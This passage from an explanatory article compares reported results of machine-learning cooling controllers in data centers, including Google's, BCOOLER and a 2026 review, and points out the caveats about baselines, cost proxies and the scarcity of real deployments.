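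*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* claims that this paper by Lu and colleagues, who worked at Google, criticized Google's 40 percent result for lacking peer review and reproducibility. The complaint about peer review is fair, but the paper contains neither criticism. Lu and colleagues wrote that DeepMind had "demonstrated" that machine learning could improve PUE, and they cited Gao's 2014 paper, not the 2016 post.

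The same article credits the server-floor controller with a "rigorously documented" 17.9 percent cost reduction. That number follows from the paper's table, where costs fall from 142.2 to 116.7, but these are values of the formula the controller was minimizing, which only approximates the real bill. In money, the saving was 6 percent with the old type of temperature target and about 9 percent when the software controlled the air temperature at the servers directly. Lu and colleagues say a precise figure would need longer experiments.

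Here is how the four sets of results compare:

| | Google's cooling plants, 2018 | BCOOLER, 2022 | Google's server floor, 2018 | Zhan and colleagues, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where did it run? | "Multiple" data centers | A university and a commercial complex | One large data center | A production data center |
| For how long? | Nine months on the graph | About three months per site, on alternate days | About a day per version | 2,000 hours |
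| Compared with what? | Past performance | A tuned program, on alternate days | A week of the old controllers | Not covered here |
| Reported saving | About 30% in kW/ton | 9% and 13% of energy | About 9% of cost | 14–21% of cooling energy |
| Safety result | No figures | Limits met about as often as by the conventional program, at one site | Readings near their targets as often as under the old controllers, with no count of violations | No violations |

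The savings in this table shouldn't be ranked, because each one has a different baseline and covers different equipment.

Results from real buildings are still rare. Luo and colleagues found that most earlier work on reinforcement learning for heating and cooling had been tested only in simulation. The exceptions they list controlled one room in an office building, one floor of another, and the hot-water systems of 20 houses.

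A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah), found a similar shortage in data-center research, concluding that "deployment evidence has not kept pace with algorithmic sophistication". Of the 28 studies it found that proposed a way to control a data center, 18 used only simulations or recorded data, two reached test equipment or a field site, and three reported results from a production facility. None of the 28 counted water use, although cooling towers work by evaporating water. Gamble and Gao's measure, kW/ton, doesn't count it either.

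The review is limited because one person classified the papers from their abstracts and each search returned at most ten results. Because there were so few studies, Ullah and colleagues estimate only that 46 to 82 percent relied on simulation. They also point out that companies tend not to publish their results, so there could be far more controllers running in real data centers than papers about them.
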